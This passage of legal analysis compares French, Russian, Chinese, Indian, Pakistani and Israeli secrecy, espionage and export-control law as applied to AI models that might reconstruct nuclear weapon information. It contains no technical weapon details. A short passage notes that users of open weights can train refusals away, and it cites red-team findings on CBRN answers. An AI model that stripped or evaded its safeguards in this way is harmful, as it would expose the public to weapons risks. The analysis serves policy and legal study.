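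A new French penal code took effect on 1 March 1994. Its Article 413-9, as it stood in 2011, protects documents, processes, information, computer data and files only if officials have classified them. They may classify anything whose disclosure would harm national defence or could lead someone to a defence secret. Each minister judges how much protection their department's information needs, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. *Mieux classifier pour mieux protéger* (2021), a note from the prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN), describes a reform that aimed to limit classification to what is strictly necessary and to give every classified document an end date.

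In France, people who hold a secret through their job face seven years in prison for disclosing it, or three if they were careless. Article 413-11 sets five years and a fine of €75,000 for anyone else who obtains, copies or publishes a secret. It does not cover carelessness, and French law requires intent for offences of this rank unless it expressly provides otherwise. Because the article covers only classified secrets, an AI company does not commit this offence if its model works out something that no official has classified, however dangerous the result.

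France's espionage provisions are wider and can cover unclassified information. Article 411-6 punishes anyone who delivers information to a foreign power, company or organisation, or makes it accessible to them, if its use, disclosure or combination would harm the nation's fundamental interests. "Makes accessible" could describe publishing a model's weights, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent. A bomb design that helps a distant country might also not clearly harm France's interests.

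France punishes nuclear proliferation heavily, but mainly where it involves materials and equipment. The *Code de la défense* (2023) allows up to 30 years in prison when an organised group handles nuclear materials without authorisation as part of an effort to give someone a nuclear weapon. Provoking, encouraging or inciting such an offence in any way carries up to seven years, even if the incitement has no effect. This wording resembles "encourage, or induce" in Article I, but none of these offences covers merely explaining how a weapon works. Britain's offence of facilitating someone else's weapon is much broader than the French ones. A French company that knowingly helped a weapons laboratory could still be an accomplice under ordinary criminal law.

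### A Wikipedia article about the nuclear firing order

French officials have already applied Article 413-11 to a French-language Wikipedia page about a military radio station. The page's defenders said its contents came from public sources. In June 2010 the defence ministry told the domestic intelligence service, then called the DCRI, that the page contained classified information about how the order to fire nuclear weapons is transmitted. Prosecutors opened an investigation but dropped it after the United States refused a request for legal assistance because the period for keeping the relevant data had expired.

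A second investigation opened in January 2013 after more classified details appeared. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American organisation that runs Wikipedia, refused to remove the information. In April the DCRI summoned the president of the French Wikimedia association, who had the technical power to delete pages and faced possible police custody as an accomplice. He deleted the article and posted a warning that anyone who restored it could be prosecuted. A deputy, Marie-Anne Chapdelaine, objected that the article had been online since 2009 and drew on a public interview with the officer in charge of the station. The government replied in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 23895* that it had simply applied the Penal Code.

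The government's reply mentions no trial, so a court may never have tested this view of the law. But the reply suggests that French prosecutors treat a classification as covering the information itself, not only the stamped document. On that view, it does not matter how the writer obtained the information, and a fact that a model derived independently could be a defence secret if it matched one that officials had already classified.

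The same fact can also be classified in France but public abroad. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 120976*, another deputy, François Cornut-Gentille, complained that France's partners in joint weapons programmes publish information that France classifies, in official reports and websites. A developer that trains a model on foreign government websites could therefore collect French secrets without any leak from France.

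### Archives that stay closed for ever

One French rule does depend on the nature of the information. Part II of *Article L213-2 du code du patrimoine* (Heritage Code) bars everyone from consulting public archives that could spread information allowing people to "design, manufacture, use or locate" nuclear, biological, chemical or comparably destructive weapons. Other defence secrets open after 50 years, or after 100 if they could endanger an identifiable person.

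The permanent closure dates from a 2008 law that otherwise opened the archives. In July 2008 the government said, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 22234*, that the public would have immediate access by default instead of waiting at least 30 years. The wait for defence secrets would fall from 60 years to 50. An earlier version of the law would also have permanently closed files that threatened "the security of persons", but parliament settled on the 100-year limit.

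Archivists and historians later contested a government instruction that required officials to declassify old papers formally, one by one, even after the 50 years had passed. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, struck down this requirement on 2 July 2021. A law passed the same month confirmed the ruling, as the armed forces ministry explains in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 40177*. A document's classification now ends automatically on the day the public gains the right to see it.

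The July 2021 law also allows papers on sensitive sites, weapons, nuclear deterrence and intelligence methods to stay closed past 50 years, until they lose their operational value. For papers on a weapon, that means until the French forces stop using it.

During the debates, deputies Cédric Villani and Émilie Cariou complained that officials applied the permanent closure as soon as the word "nuclear" appeared. Their amendments, collected in *Liasse amendements Article 19 (Archives)*, would have exempted papers on the health and environmental effects of nuclear weapons. People exposed to French tests in the Sahara and Polynesia needed such papers to claim compensation, and some of the documents they obtained had blank pages. If the deputies were right, the closed category includes many papers that would not help anyone build a bomb.

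### Digitised archives as training data

A developer may want to train a model on scanned archives because they contain technical writing that is not on the web. If the papers opened lawfully after 50 years, the defence-secrecy offences no longer apply to them, because their classification ended when they opened. The archivists assess each file on its own, and the archive rules do not require the developer to consider whether a model might combine two opened files to produce information that a closed file would have revealed.

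Permanently closed papers are never declassified automatically. If an archive scanned some by mistake and put them online, much as Los Alamos once left a secret report on its open shelves, any that were validly classified would still be defence secrets. A developer that copied them without knowing they were secret would lack the intent that Article 413-11 requires. Once officials warned it, the developer could delete the scans, but to remove what a model had learned from them, it would have to retrain the model or try an unlearning method.

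The Heritage Code's closure applies only to public archives and does not make the knowledge in them illegal. It can cover a paper that nobody ever classified. If a retired engineer kept a copy of such a paper at home, publishing it might break a professional duty but would not disclose a defence secret.

### A French model that rebuilds a secret

Suppose a French company publishes a model's weights, and a student uses the model to combine old journal articles into an accurate account of part of a nuclear weapon. If no French official has ever classified that information, neither the student nor the company has disclosed a defence secret. Selling the account to a foreign government could still be espionage.

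If the account matches something already classified, the text of Article 413-11 arguably covers the student, who has obtained the information, and the company, which may have published it. Neither knew that it was secret, so probably neither has committed an offence. That would change if officials warned them, as the DCRI warned the Wikimedia Foundation. A student who then posted the account online would risk prosecution, and so might a company that kept offering the weights.

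Officials might prefer not to warn anyone, because a warning would confirm that the student's account was right. The person in most danger would be an engineer with a security clearance who said publicly that the account was correct.

### Russia: a published list and unpublished ones

Like American law, Russian law starts from a list of subjects, but it relies on officials to decide what is secret. Article 5 of the Russian Federation's *On State Secrets* (1993) names the development, technology, production, storage and disposal of nuclear munitions, as well as their components and fissile materials. President Yeltsin approved a longer list on 30 November 1995, and the government newspaper printed it that December, according to FAS's *Russian Presidential Edict No. 1203* (1995). A later version of the list, *Перечень сведений, отнесенных к государственной тайне* (1995), includes the results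 of past work on weapons of mass destruction, the design of nuclear charges, and advances in nuclear science that would allow a qualitatively new level of weapon. The defence ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, are among the bodies that control this information.

Information in those categories becomes secret only through classification. The 1993 law defines a state secret as information that the state protects, and classification as the introduction of the restrictions. Камалова, in *Вопросы формирования объекта правового режима государственной тайны*, likewise describes the body of state secrets as taking shape through classification and declassification. But officials should impose the restrictions when someone obtains or develops the information, or even beforehand, which in a weapons laboratory comes close to making information secret from the moment it is created.

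An AI developer can read the president's list, but each agency also draws up a detailed list of its own secrets. That list may itself be secret, so the developer may be unable to read the entries that matter. An organisation that produces something sensitive not covered by any list must classify it provisionally and propose an addition within a month. The agency then has three months to decide.

Unlike the French Penal Code, the Russian law has a procedure for privately owned information. Under Article 10, officials may classify information owned by a company or an individual if it falls within the list. The state compensates the owner, who signs an agreement not to distribute the information. An owner who refuses to sign receives a warning about the penalties for disclosure and can challenge the decision in court. Officials may not restrict foreigners' ownership of information if the foreigners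 obtained it without breaking Russian law. These details follow the law as amended to 2007. The Russian text, *О государственной тайне* (Российская Федерация, 1993), lists seven later amending laws between 2009 and 2015.

### Russian offences and the use of open sources

Under Article 283 of the Russian Criminal Code, people who disclose a state secret that was entrusted to them, or that they learned through their service, work or studies, ordinarily face up to four years in prison. Article 283.1 covers outsiders who obtain a secret by theft, deception, threats or other illegal means, which do not include working it out from published papers. Treason, under Article 275, includes espionage by a Russian citizen and now carries up to life in prison. Espionage covers state secrets and also any other information that a person collects on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service for use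 against Russia.

Two Russian cases show that relying on open sources is an uncertain defence. Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on radioactive contamination from the Northern Fleet. He said he had used open sources. A St Petersburg court acquitted him of treason in December 1999 because the charges rested on secret and retroactive rules. Igor Sutyagin, an arms-control researcher in Moscow, gave a British firm information about Russian weapons that he also said was public. In 2004 a court sentenced him to 15 years for treason, after prosecutors described the firm as a front for American intelligence.

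### Russia's AI law and secret data

President Putin signed Russia's first law on AI in July 2026. It covers models with at least a billion parameters. Some provisions took effect on 1 September, and others are due to take effect on 1 March 2027. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that parliament dropped earlier rules allocating liability. Only developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of Russian-controlled systems, must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. A national model may include foreign components under an open licence.

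Other developers have no comparable duties. Гирич, Ермохин and colleagues (2026), in *Новые законы в России*, an analysis from the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, criticise the lack of safety rules for companies that provide models and for their users. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) reports that foreign models remain legal, although the government may reserve some uses for Russian ones. The explanatory note mentions government information systems, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

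None of these four accounts mentions a rule on state secrets or weapons, and no Russian authority appears to have explained publicly how the 1993 law applies to AI models, but some of the law's general rules fit a model. It treats any physical medium that expresses secret information as a "carrier", which would include a disk holding weights trained on secret papers. A carrier whose parts are classified at different levels takes the highest of those levels, so one top-secret document in the training data could make the whole file top secret. The AI law gives developers of sovereign and national models a right to training data, so an agency that supplies the data would need to remove any secrets first.

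The AI law could also matter under Article I. The Russian state must officially confirm that a sovereign or national model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". If the officials knew that the model would substantially help a particular foreign weapons programme, an accuser could cite their decision, even though a private company made the model.

### A Russian model that rebuilds a secret

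If a Russian company's model produces the same account from the same journals, the company has not stolen anything. If no official has classified the information, publishing it is probably not a disclosure of a state secret. But officials who learn of it can classify the company's own result, and the company would then have to keep it secret. An open-weight developer could hardly comply, since any user could get the same result by asking the model the same question.

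The company's position is worse if Rosatom had already classified the information. Its engineers learned the information through their work, so prosecutors could argue that Article 283 covers them even though nobody gave them a secret. The engineers could reply, much as Nikitin's defenders did, that they could not know what was on an unpublished list. A French company in the same position would have a stronger defence, because outsiders commit an offence under French law only if they act intentionally.

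A Russian who sends the model's answer to a colleague abroad takes the greatest risk. If prosecutors can show that a foreign intelligence service asked for the answer, sending it may be treason, even if every source was public and no official had classified the result. The law would not apply in the same way to the foreign developer of a model that the Russian had downloaded, because Russian officials cannot restrict the developer's ownership of information that it lawfully compiled abroad.

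## Chinese secrecy law, export controls and open-weight models

Article I binds China as it binds France and Russia, but Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026 an industry ministry official said Chinese open models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That total probably includes repeated and automated downloads, so it is a poor guide to the number of users.

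### Secrets that officials determine

China's legislature revised its 1988 secrecy law in 2010 and again in February 2024. The current text, the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), took effect in May 2024. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a law firm's note, points out that the latest revision kept the original definition of a state secret. Article 2, reproduced in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that officials have designated as secret through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time.

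China, like France, makes information secret by classifying it. Defence and science are among the subjects the law lists, but a weapon design in one of those fields becomes secret only when an official classifies it. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) describes a regulation that also requires bodies with classification powers to draw up lists of their secrets. As in Russia, an AI developer cannot count on seeing those lists.

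The 2024 revision added a requirement that government bodies and other organisations protect data that become secret once gathered or linked. Bethe and Kidder disagreed in 1979 about whether collecting public articles created something new, and the Chinese legislature has taken Bethe's side for official data. But the duty applies to organisations that handle the state's data. It does not specify what a private company must do about a model that makes similar connections between public web pages.

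Officials have paid more attention to leaks. China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024) quotes the national secrecy administration as saying that digital technology had made secrets "increasingly difficult" to manage. Internet companies must stop the spread of suspected secrets and report them. The authorities have also warned officials and researchers not to paste classified material into AI tools. These warnings don't address what a model might work out on its own, but they matter to developers because a company that trained its next model on its users' conversations could end up with a state secret in the weights.

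### A Chinese model that rebuilds a secret

If a Chinese company's model uses old journal articles to produce an accurate account of part of a nuclear weapon, the information is not a state secret unless an official has classified it. The company may still be at risk under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who illegally supplies foreigners with state secrets "or intelligence". In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted intelligence to include matters that affect national security and are not yet public. Supplying a document with no secrecy marking can be a crime if the defendant should have known that it affected national security. The sentence can be life in prison, or death in the gravest cases.

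Under the same court interpretation, someone who posts a state secret on the internet for everyone to read can instead face up to seven years in prison under Article 398, which covers carelessness as well as intent but does not mention intelligence. Publishing weights openly resembles posting a secret online, so a company that did it would probably commit no secrecy offence if the account matched nothing officials had classified. If it did match, the company would be worse off than a French one, which commits an offence only if it acts intentionally.

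Sending the same account to a named foreign customer carries much more legal risk, because Article 111 could apply even if the account has not been classified. Chinese secrecy law is therefore harsher on a company that answers one foreigner's question than on one that publishes its model's weights.

### The Atomic Energy Law and nuclear exports

China had no general law on atomic energy until 2026, although one first appeared in the legislature's plans in the 1990s. According to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People’s Republic of China*, legislators adopted the law in September 2025 after three readings, and it took effect on 15 January 2026. According to the National People's Congress' *China adopts atomic energy law* (2025), it affirms China's treaty obligations and states that China "opposes and prohibits all forms of nuclear proliferation activities".

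"All forms" is about as broad as "in any way" in Article I, and the prohibition is not limited to acts of the state. A prosecutor could try to use it against a company, but it reads as a statement of national policy, and a court would have to decide whether publishing a general-purpose model is a proliferation activity. The provision is more useful as evidence that the Chinese government accepts that it should control private proliferation. American negotiators refused to write such an obligation into the NPT.

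China's 1997 regulations on nuclear exports commit it to a policy of neither encouraging proliferation nor helping other countries develop nuclear weapons. China once kept a separate list for equipment and technology with both civil and nuclear uses. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) mentions it among several lists that the government was about to bring under one regulation. The current licensing catalogue, 商务部、海关总署's *2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), issued by the commerce ministry and the customs administration, has applied since 1 January 2026. Such lists name particular items, and a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to be one of them.

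The catch-all in China's Export Control Law of 2020 is the rule that best fits an AI developer. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or should know, that the technology may be used to design or produce weapons of mass destruction. The word "may" sets a much lower bar than "will" in section 47 of the British act. A company could argue that giving weights away to everyone is not an export, and no Chinese court or ministry seems to have ruled on that under this law.

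If the catch-all does apply, a company whose testers had found nuclear uplift would have to apply for a licence and explain why. Officials who granted the licence would then know what the model could do, which under the knowledge standard would bring the Chinese government closer to breaching Article I than if the company had never tested. A company that had run no tests could argue that it had no reason to apply.

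### What the AI rules require before release

China regulated chatbots earlier than most countries. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike, as CFG notes, but they concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing what an advanced model can do. The measures cover services for the public in China and require a security assessment where a service could influence public opinion. A company that only uploaded weights for others to download could argue that the measures do not cover it. Most leading developers also run a chatbot in China, though, so they have to deal with the regulators anyway.

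In September 2024 a national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training material. A revision a year later added a warning about extremists and terrorists.

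This is sound advice, and OpenAI partly followed the same practice with gpt-oss. But the framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. It also covers amateurs and terrorists, not governments. Removing weapons documents from the training text would do less to stop a competent physicist, who could ask the model about ordinary physics and engineering and draw the conclusions himself.

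Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has what it needs to hold back a dangerous model. That is plausible for a chatbot a company wants to offer to Chinese users. When a company wants to release weights, the existing rules give officials many ways to pressure it but no clear test of what the model could add to a weapons programme.

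In the summer of 2026, it was unclear whether Beijing would tighten the rules. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought a regulatory shift might be near as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and similar models closed in on the best American ones. Later that summer, Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI but also called for new laws and systems to monitor risks. The research firm Trivium China (2026) attributed the decision to commercial interests, since open models bring foreign users to Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce.

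### Published tests of Chinese models

No leading Chinese developer appears to have published a test of how much its model would help a nuclear weapons scientist. The leading American developers have not published one either, but Anthropic had NNSA test Claude. Nobody has disclosed a comparable arrangement between a Chinese developer and China's weapons laboratories.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broad set of risk tests of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. Its weapons tests covered biology and chemistry. In January 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American security company, reported that DeepSeek's R1 was about three and a half times as likely as two American models to produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Enkrypt measured how readily the models answered but did not assess the quality of the answers, and R1 is now several generations old.

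A model's willingness to answer also matters much less when its weights are open, since users can train the refusals away. Even an enforceable licence may not help. CFG notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although Meta's terms forbade it. Outsiders need to know how much an expert could do with an altered copy, and there is no public answer for any of the leading Chinese models.

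### The draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that has already become public through open-source release or academic papers.

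*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article by Rong Zhihui (2026), sets out the draft's thresholds for language models. A model would need a licence if its developer trained it on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. It would also need one if it took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

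Rong applied the tests to current models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls would still have little effect on versions whose weights are already public, but this exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

The ranking test is odd because a model could drop out of the controls when a competitor released something better, even though its own abilities had not changed.

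How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how foreigners get it, as a commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
| As a small version running on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
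| From weights already public | Outside the controls |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installed locally abroad in other cases | Ordinary licence |

The ministry described the automatic licence for open-source releases as close to "report and export". The American rule of January 2025 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but did not control open weights, so the Chinese draft is slightly stricter on paper.

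The draft relies on computing power, size and general rank, which are the wrong measures for nuclear purposes. They are rough signs of ability, and a smaller model that was very good at weapons physics could fall below all three thresholds. The provision closest to nuclear secrecy is the ban on models trained on core data, which would presumably cover weapons-test records. The ban would therefore stop a weapons laboratory from exporting a model trained on its own files, but it would do much less about a commercial model that reached useful conclusions from public text.

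The ministry also cited other dangers. Its spokesperson singled out software that writes malicious code and could help an attacker get into defence or government systems, and warned about what might happen if non-state groups obtained it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's rivalry with the United States. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an analyst calls the listing of AI a new measure against proliferation, meaning the spread of technology in general.

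The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final list by early December. Until they do, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. On the form, they must state the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use.

### Registration or approval

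DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first developers known to have gone through the process. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported on 23 October that both had completed registration for open-source release as well as licensing abroad (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released.

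AsiaOne's English-language report, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), called this state approval. The difference in wording matters legally because, if officials could have refused, their consent was an act of the state, like the British authorisation under section 48. If they merely received a form, the release was still the company's decision, and the state only knew about it. The Chinese wording and the notice both point to registration, but an accuser could fairly say that a company treats the process as permission when it waits for it to finish before publishing.

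The question will largely disappear if the draft becomes law as it stands, because every new open release of a restricted Chinese model would come with a licence, which is an official act even when it is granted automatically. American officials insist that they do not approve releases, and they leave no record of such an act.

### Does a Chinese release count as China's act?

Those who think it does can point to the government's influence over private firms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and Communist Party committees sit inside many companies. The government can also overrule a company's largest decisions. Rong recounts the case of Manus, an AI company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus said the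 deal was off. The government also consulted the leading developers on the October draft and openly promotes their models abroad.

Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, this evidence mostly shows power that Beijing could use. As with the contras, an accuser would have to show that officials instructed or directed the release itself. The Manus case shows that Beijing can stop a transaction, but Washington stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners in June 2026, and few people would conclude that Claude's answers are therefore acts of the United States. Chinese officials' pride in download figures is also well short of adopting the releases as the state's own.

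Some evidence suggests that companies have made these decisions themselves. The founder of a start-up told 财联社 that before the October draft, firms had to judge for themselves what the rules allowed and often held back abroad as a result. This is evidence against the idea that officials were choosing which models to release, at least among smaller companies.

The better view is that an ordinary release by DeepSeek or Moonshot is not an act of the Chinese state, and that the same test must apply to Chinese and American companies. But because the Chinese government supervises its companies closely, it would find it harder to claim that it did not know about a transfer. If knowingly letting a transfer to a weapons programme continue counts as assistance, a government that can halt a sale to Meta would also struggle to argue that it could not halt one to a weapons laboratory.

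The licensing system gives officials more information about some transfers than others. An open-source release has no particular recipient to name on the form, and officials have little reason to ask what a model can do when the licence is automatic. They would probably not know enough for China to breach Article I, even though a foreign weapons programme could keep the weights permanently. If a foreign institute wanted a restricted model installed on its own computers, the developer would need an ordinary licence. Officials would learn from the application who wanted the model and why, and granting the licence for a weapons institute in a non-nuclear-weapon state would be China's own decision.

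## India, Pakistan and Israel: nuclear secrecy without an Article I pledge

Anyone in India, Pakistan or Israel can download Chinese and American open-weight models. All three countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never officially confirmed it, and none has joined the NPT. Article I therefore forbids China, the United States and the other nuclear-weapon states from helping them make more nuclear weapons, but it places no duty on the three countries.

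### Help to the three countries and help from them

Officials in Washington or Beijing could not claim to be unaware of these weapons programmes, as they might with a secret one. They would still need to know that a model would substantially help one of the programmes, and experienced weapons laboratories have less to gain than beginners. India may be a partial exception. It announced a hydrogen bomb test in May 1998, but K. Santhanam, a defence scientist involved in the tests, said in 2009 that the bomb had fallen well short of its intended yield. Better modelling might be more useful to India than to a country with a proven design, though nobody has publicly shown that a commercial model could provide it.

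The five nuclear-weapon states have already tolerated indirect help to India. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Critics of the American deal behind the exemption argued that it breached Article I, because imported reactor fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. All five states belonged to the Group and allowed the exemption. This suggests that they do not think Article I forbids help with civil reactors merely because it frees resources for weapons, though their position is not an agreement among all NPT members. By the same reasoning, releasing a model that Indian engineers used to run power stations would not breach Article I.

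Sarvam AI in Bengaluru and AI21 Labs in Tel Aviv have both published model weights. Neither India nor Israel would breach Article I through such a release, even if its government had ordered it. An NPT member without nuclear weapons might still breach Article II if its weapons laboratory sought help from one of these models.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. Members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal took legal effect, but Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to assist North Korea's weapons programme either way.

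India has made a political pledge that covers part of what Article I would prohibit. In September 2008 its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said India would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. Otherwise, limits on an Indian, Pakistani or Israeli AI developer have to come from national law and the Security Council.

### India: a restriction that needs an order

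Section 18 of India's Atomic Energy Act 1962 borrows much of its wording from the British act of 1946. The British ban applies automatically, but under the Government of India's *Section 18 in The Atomic Energy Act, 1962* (1962), the central government must first issue an order restricting information about an atomic plant, its purpose and operation, or the processes used in it. After that, nobody may disclose, obtain or try to obtain the information.

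The section can cover information that someone has worked out privately. A separate clause deals with what officials learn in their jobs, so the general ban would add little if it covered only official information. An order could therefore apply to an Indian company whose model derived a restricted enrichment process from published physics. It could also apply to a user who asked the model for the process, because attempting to obtain restricted information is itself an offence. The British act of 1946, by contrast, punishes only disclosure.

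Without an order, the company and the user would not breach this part of the section, however dangerous the answer. They could also repeat information that was already public, provided that the earlier disclosure did not breach the section. Like the British act, section 18 concerns plants, so it covers enrichment and reactors much better than bomb design. It does not expressly require the person to know that the information is restricted, though Indian courts usually presume that a crime requires a guilty mind.

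India's Supreme Court has given the government wide discretion in using this power. In November 1995 a report by the country's nuclear regulator documented 130 safety concerns at nuclear installations, according to the judgment by Sinha. The People's Union for Civil Liberties asked for the report, but the government refused, calling it secret, and the court upheld the refusal in 2004. That case concerned reactor safety, not weapons, so an AI developer that challenged an order on enrichment could expect even less sympathy from the court.

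Parliament replaced the 1962 act in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, or SHANTI Act, which opens nuclear power to private companies. Under Section 39, the central government still decides whether to restrict information, and may restrict six kinds. The restriction depends on the subject of the information, so it would probably cover a private company's own findings on a restricted subject, but they would become secret only if the government acted.

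Sources differ on when the new act took effect. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's note, gives 21 December 2025, while Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill* says the government first had to announce a starting date. The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) gives 21 December as the date of publication, so the law firm may have treated the publication date as the starting date. The Department of Atomic Energy was still consulting on draft rules in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. A developer would need advice on which act applies, but under either act its legal position depends mainly on what the government has restricted.

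India's export controls are a more immediate concern for a company that wants to publish weights. They cover technology on a national list, and the Directorate General of Foreign Trade's *Handbook on India's Strategic Trade Control System* (2026) defines technology to include "information embodied in software", as well as instruction and consulting. This definition avoids a problem with the British enrichment regulations, which may not cover a general-purpose model if its weights count as software. It excludes information in the public domain.

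A catch-all rule extends the controls to unlisted items. An exporter may need a licence if it knows or has reason to believe that an item "has a potential risk of use in" weapons of mass destruction, or if the Directorate has notified it in writing. This test is much easier to meet than the British requirement that an act will help someone build a weapon. An Indian company whose tests had found nuclear uplift would clearly meet it, but a company that had never tested could wait for written notice before applying for a licence. The controls also apply to Indian companies' subsidiaries abroad, so uploading the weights from another country would not avoid them. The handbook does not mention model weights or explain whether offering a file to the whole world is an export.

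### Pakistan: insiders, exporters and spies

Pakistan protects its nuclear programme mainly by controlling the people who work in it. The National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, oversees the country's nuclear arsenal and the organisations that develop it. Malik (2016), in *Workers’ rights*, reports a Supreme Court ruling that staff of these organisations could take employment disputes to court. The government had resisted this, but the judges held that allowing such cases would not affect the secrecy of sensitive programmes.

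An amendment to the Pakistan Army Act, reproduced by CYRILLA, an online collection of laws on digital rights, provides up to five years in prison for disclosing information "acquired in official capacity" that may harm national security. It applies to anyone who is or has been subject to the act, including retired personnel, but not to a software developer who has never served.

The Official Secrets Act 1923, which Pakistan and India inherited from British rule, applies more broadly. In May 2024 a Pakistani government committee decided that people who share leaked documents are as culpable as those who leak them, according to *Classified Matters*, a circular from Pakistan's Cabinet Division. The circular mentions a penalty of two years in prison. A company that trained a model on leaked Pakistani papers and published the weights could expect the government to treat it as having shared them.

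The act's spying offence covers anyone who, for a purpose harmful to the state, collects or publishes information that might be useful to an enemy, even if it does not come from an official source. A student who used a model to reconstruct a Pakistani weapon design for a foreign agent could therefore commit the offence. A developer that published a general-purpose model would normally lack the harmful purpose.

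Pakistan tightened its export law after the A. Q. Khan affair. Khan, who had led the country's uranium enrichment work, confessed on television in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology abroad. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. That September, parliament passed an export control act covering goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons, with sentences of up to 14 years. The act also applies to Pakistani citizens abroad, and it requires exporters to notify the authorities if they suspect a customer wants their technology for such weapons.

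The notification duty could work for a hosted service, whose operator might notice that an account belonged to a foreign laboratory. It is hard to apply to open weights, because the publisher has no particular customer to suspect. No Pakistani court or ministry appears to have said publicly how the act applies to AI.

### Israel: the Vanunu case and the military censor

Israeli law comes closest of the three to secrecy by nature, in which information is secret because of its subject, even before any official has seen it. The Penal Law of 1977 protects information that state security requires people to keep secret, as well as subjects that the government has declared secret. Disclosing it without authority is aggravated espionage even if no foreign agent is involved, and collecting or preparing it can also be a crime. An Israeli whose chatbot pieced together an accurate account of the country's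 weapons from foreign articles therefore could not rely on the defense that nothing was marked classified. To be acquitted, they might have to persuade a court that security did not require secrecy for something anyone could work out.

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona until 1985. He took photographs inside the plant and gave them, with a detailed description, to the London *Sunday Times*, which published his account on 5 October 1986. Outside experts who studied the material concluded that Israel had far more weapons than they had thought. By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him. In 1988 a court in Jerusalem convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage after a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004 the authorities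 have barred him from leaving the country, saying he still knows secrets.

Vanunu said he wanted to inform the public, but the courts did not accept this as a defence, and it did not help him that he had given the information to a newspaper rather than a hostile government. An Israeli company therefore could not assume that publishing a model's weights is legally safer than answering one foreigner's questions, though it probably is in China.

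The comparison with an AI model is limited, though. Vanunu's account was valuable because he had been inside the plant and had photographs to prove it. A model trained on foreign speculation about Dimona can repeat or combine that speculation, but a reader cannot know which parts are right. An engineer from the plant who corrected the model's answers would be much more like Vanunu than the company that built the model would be.

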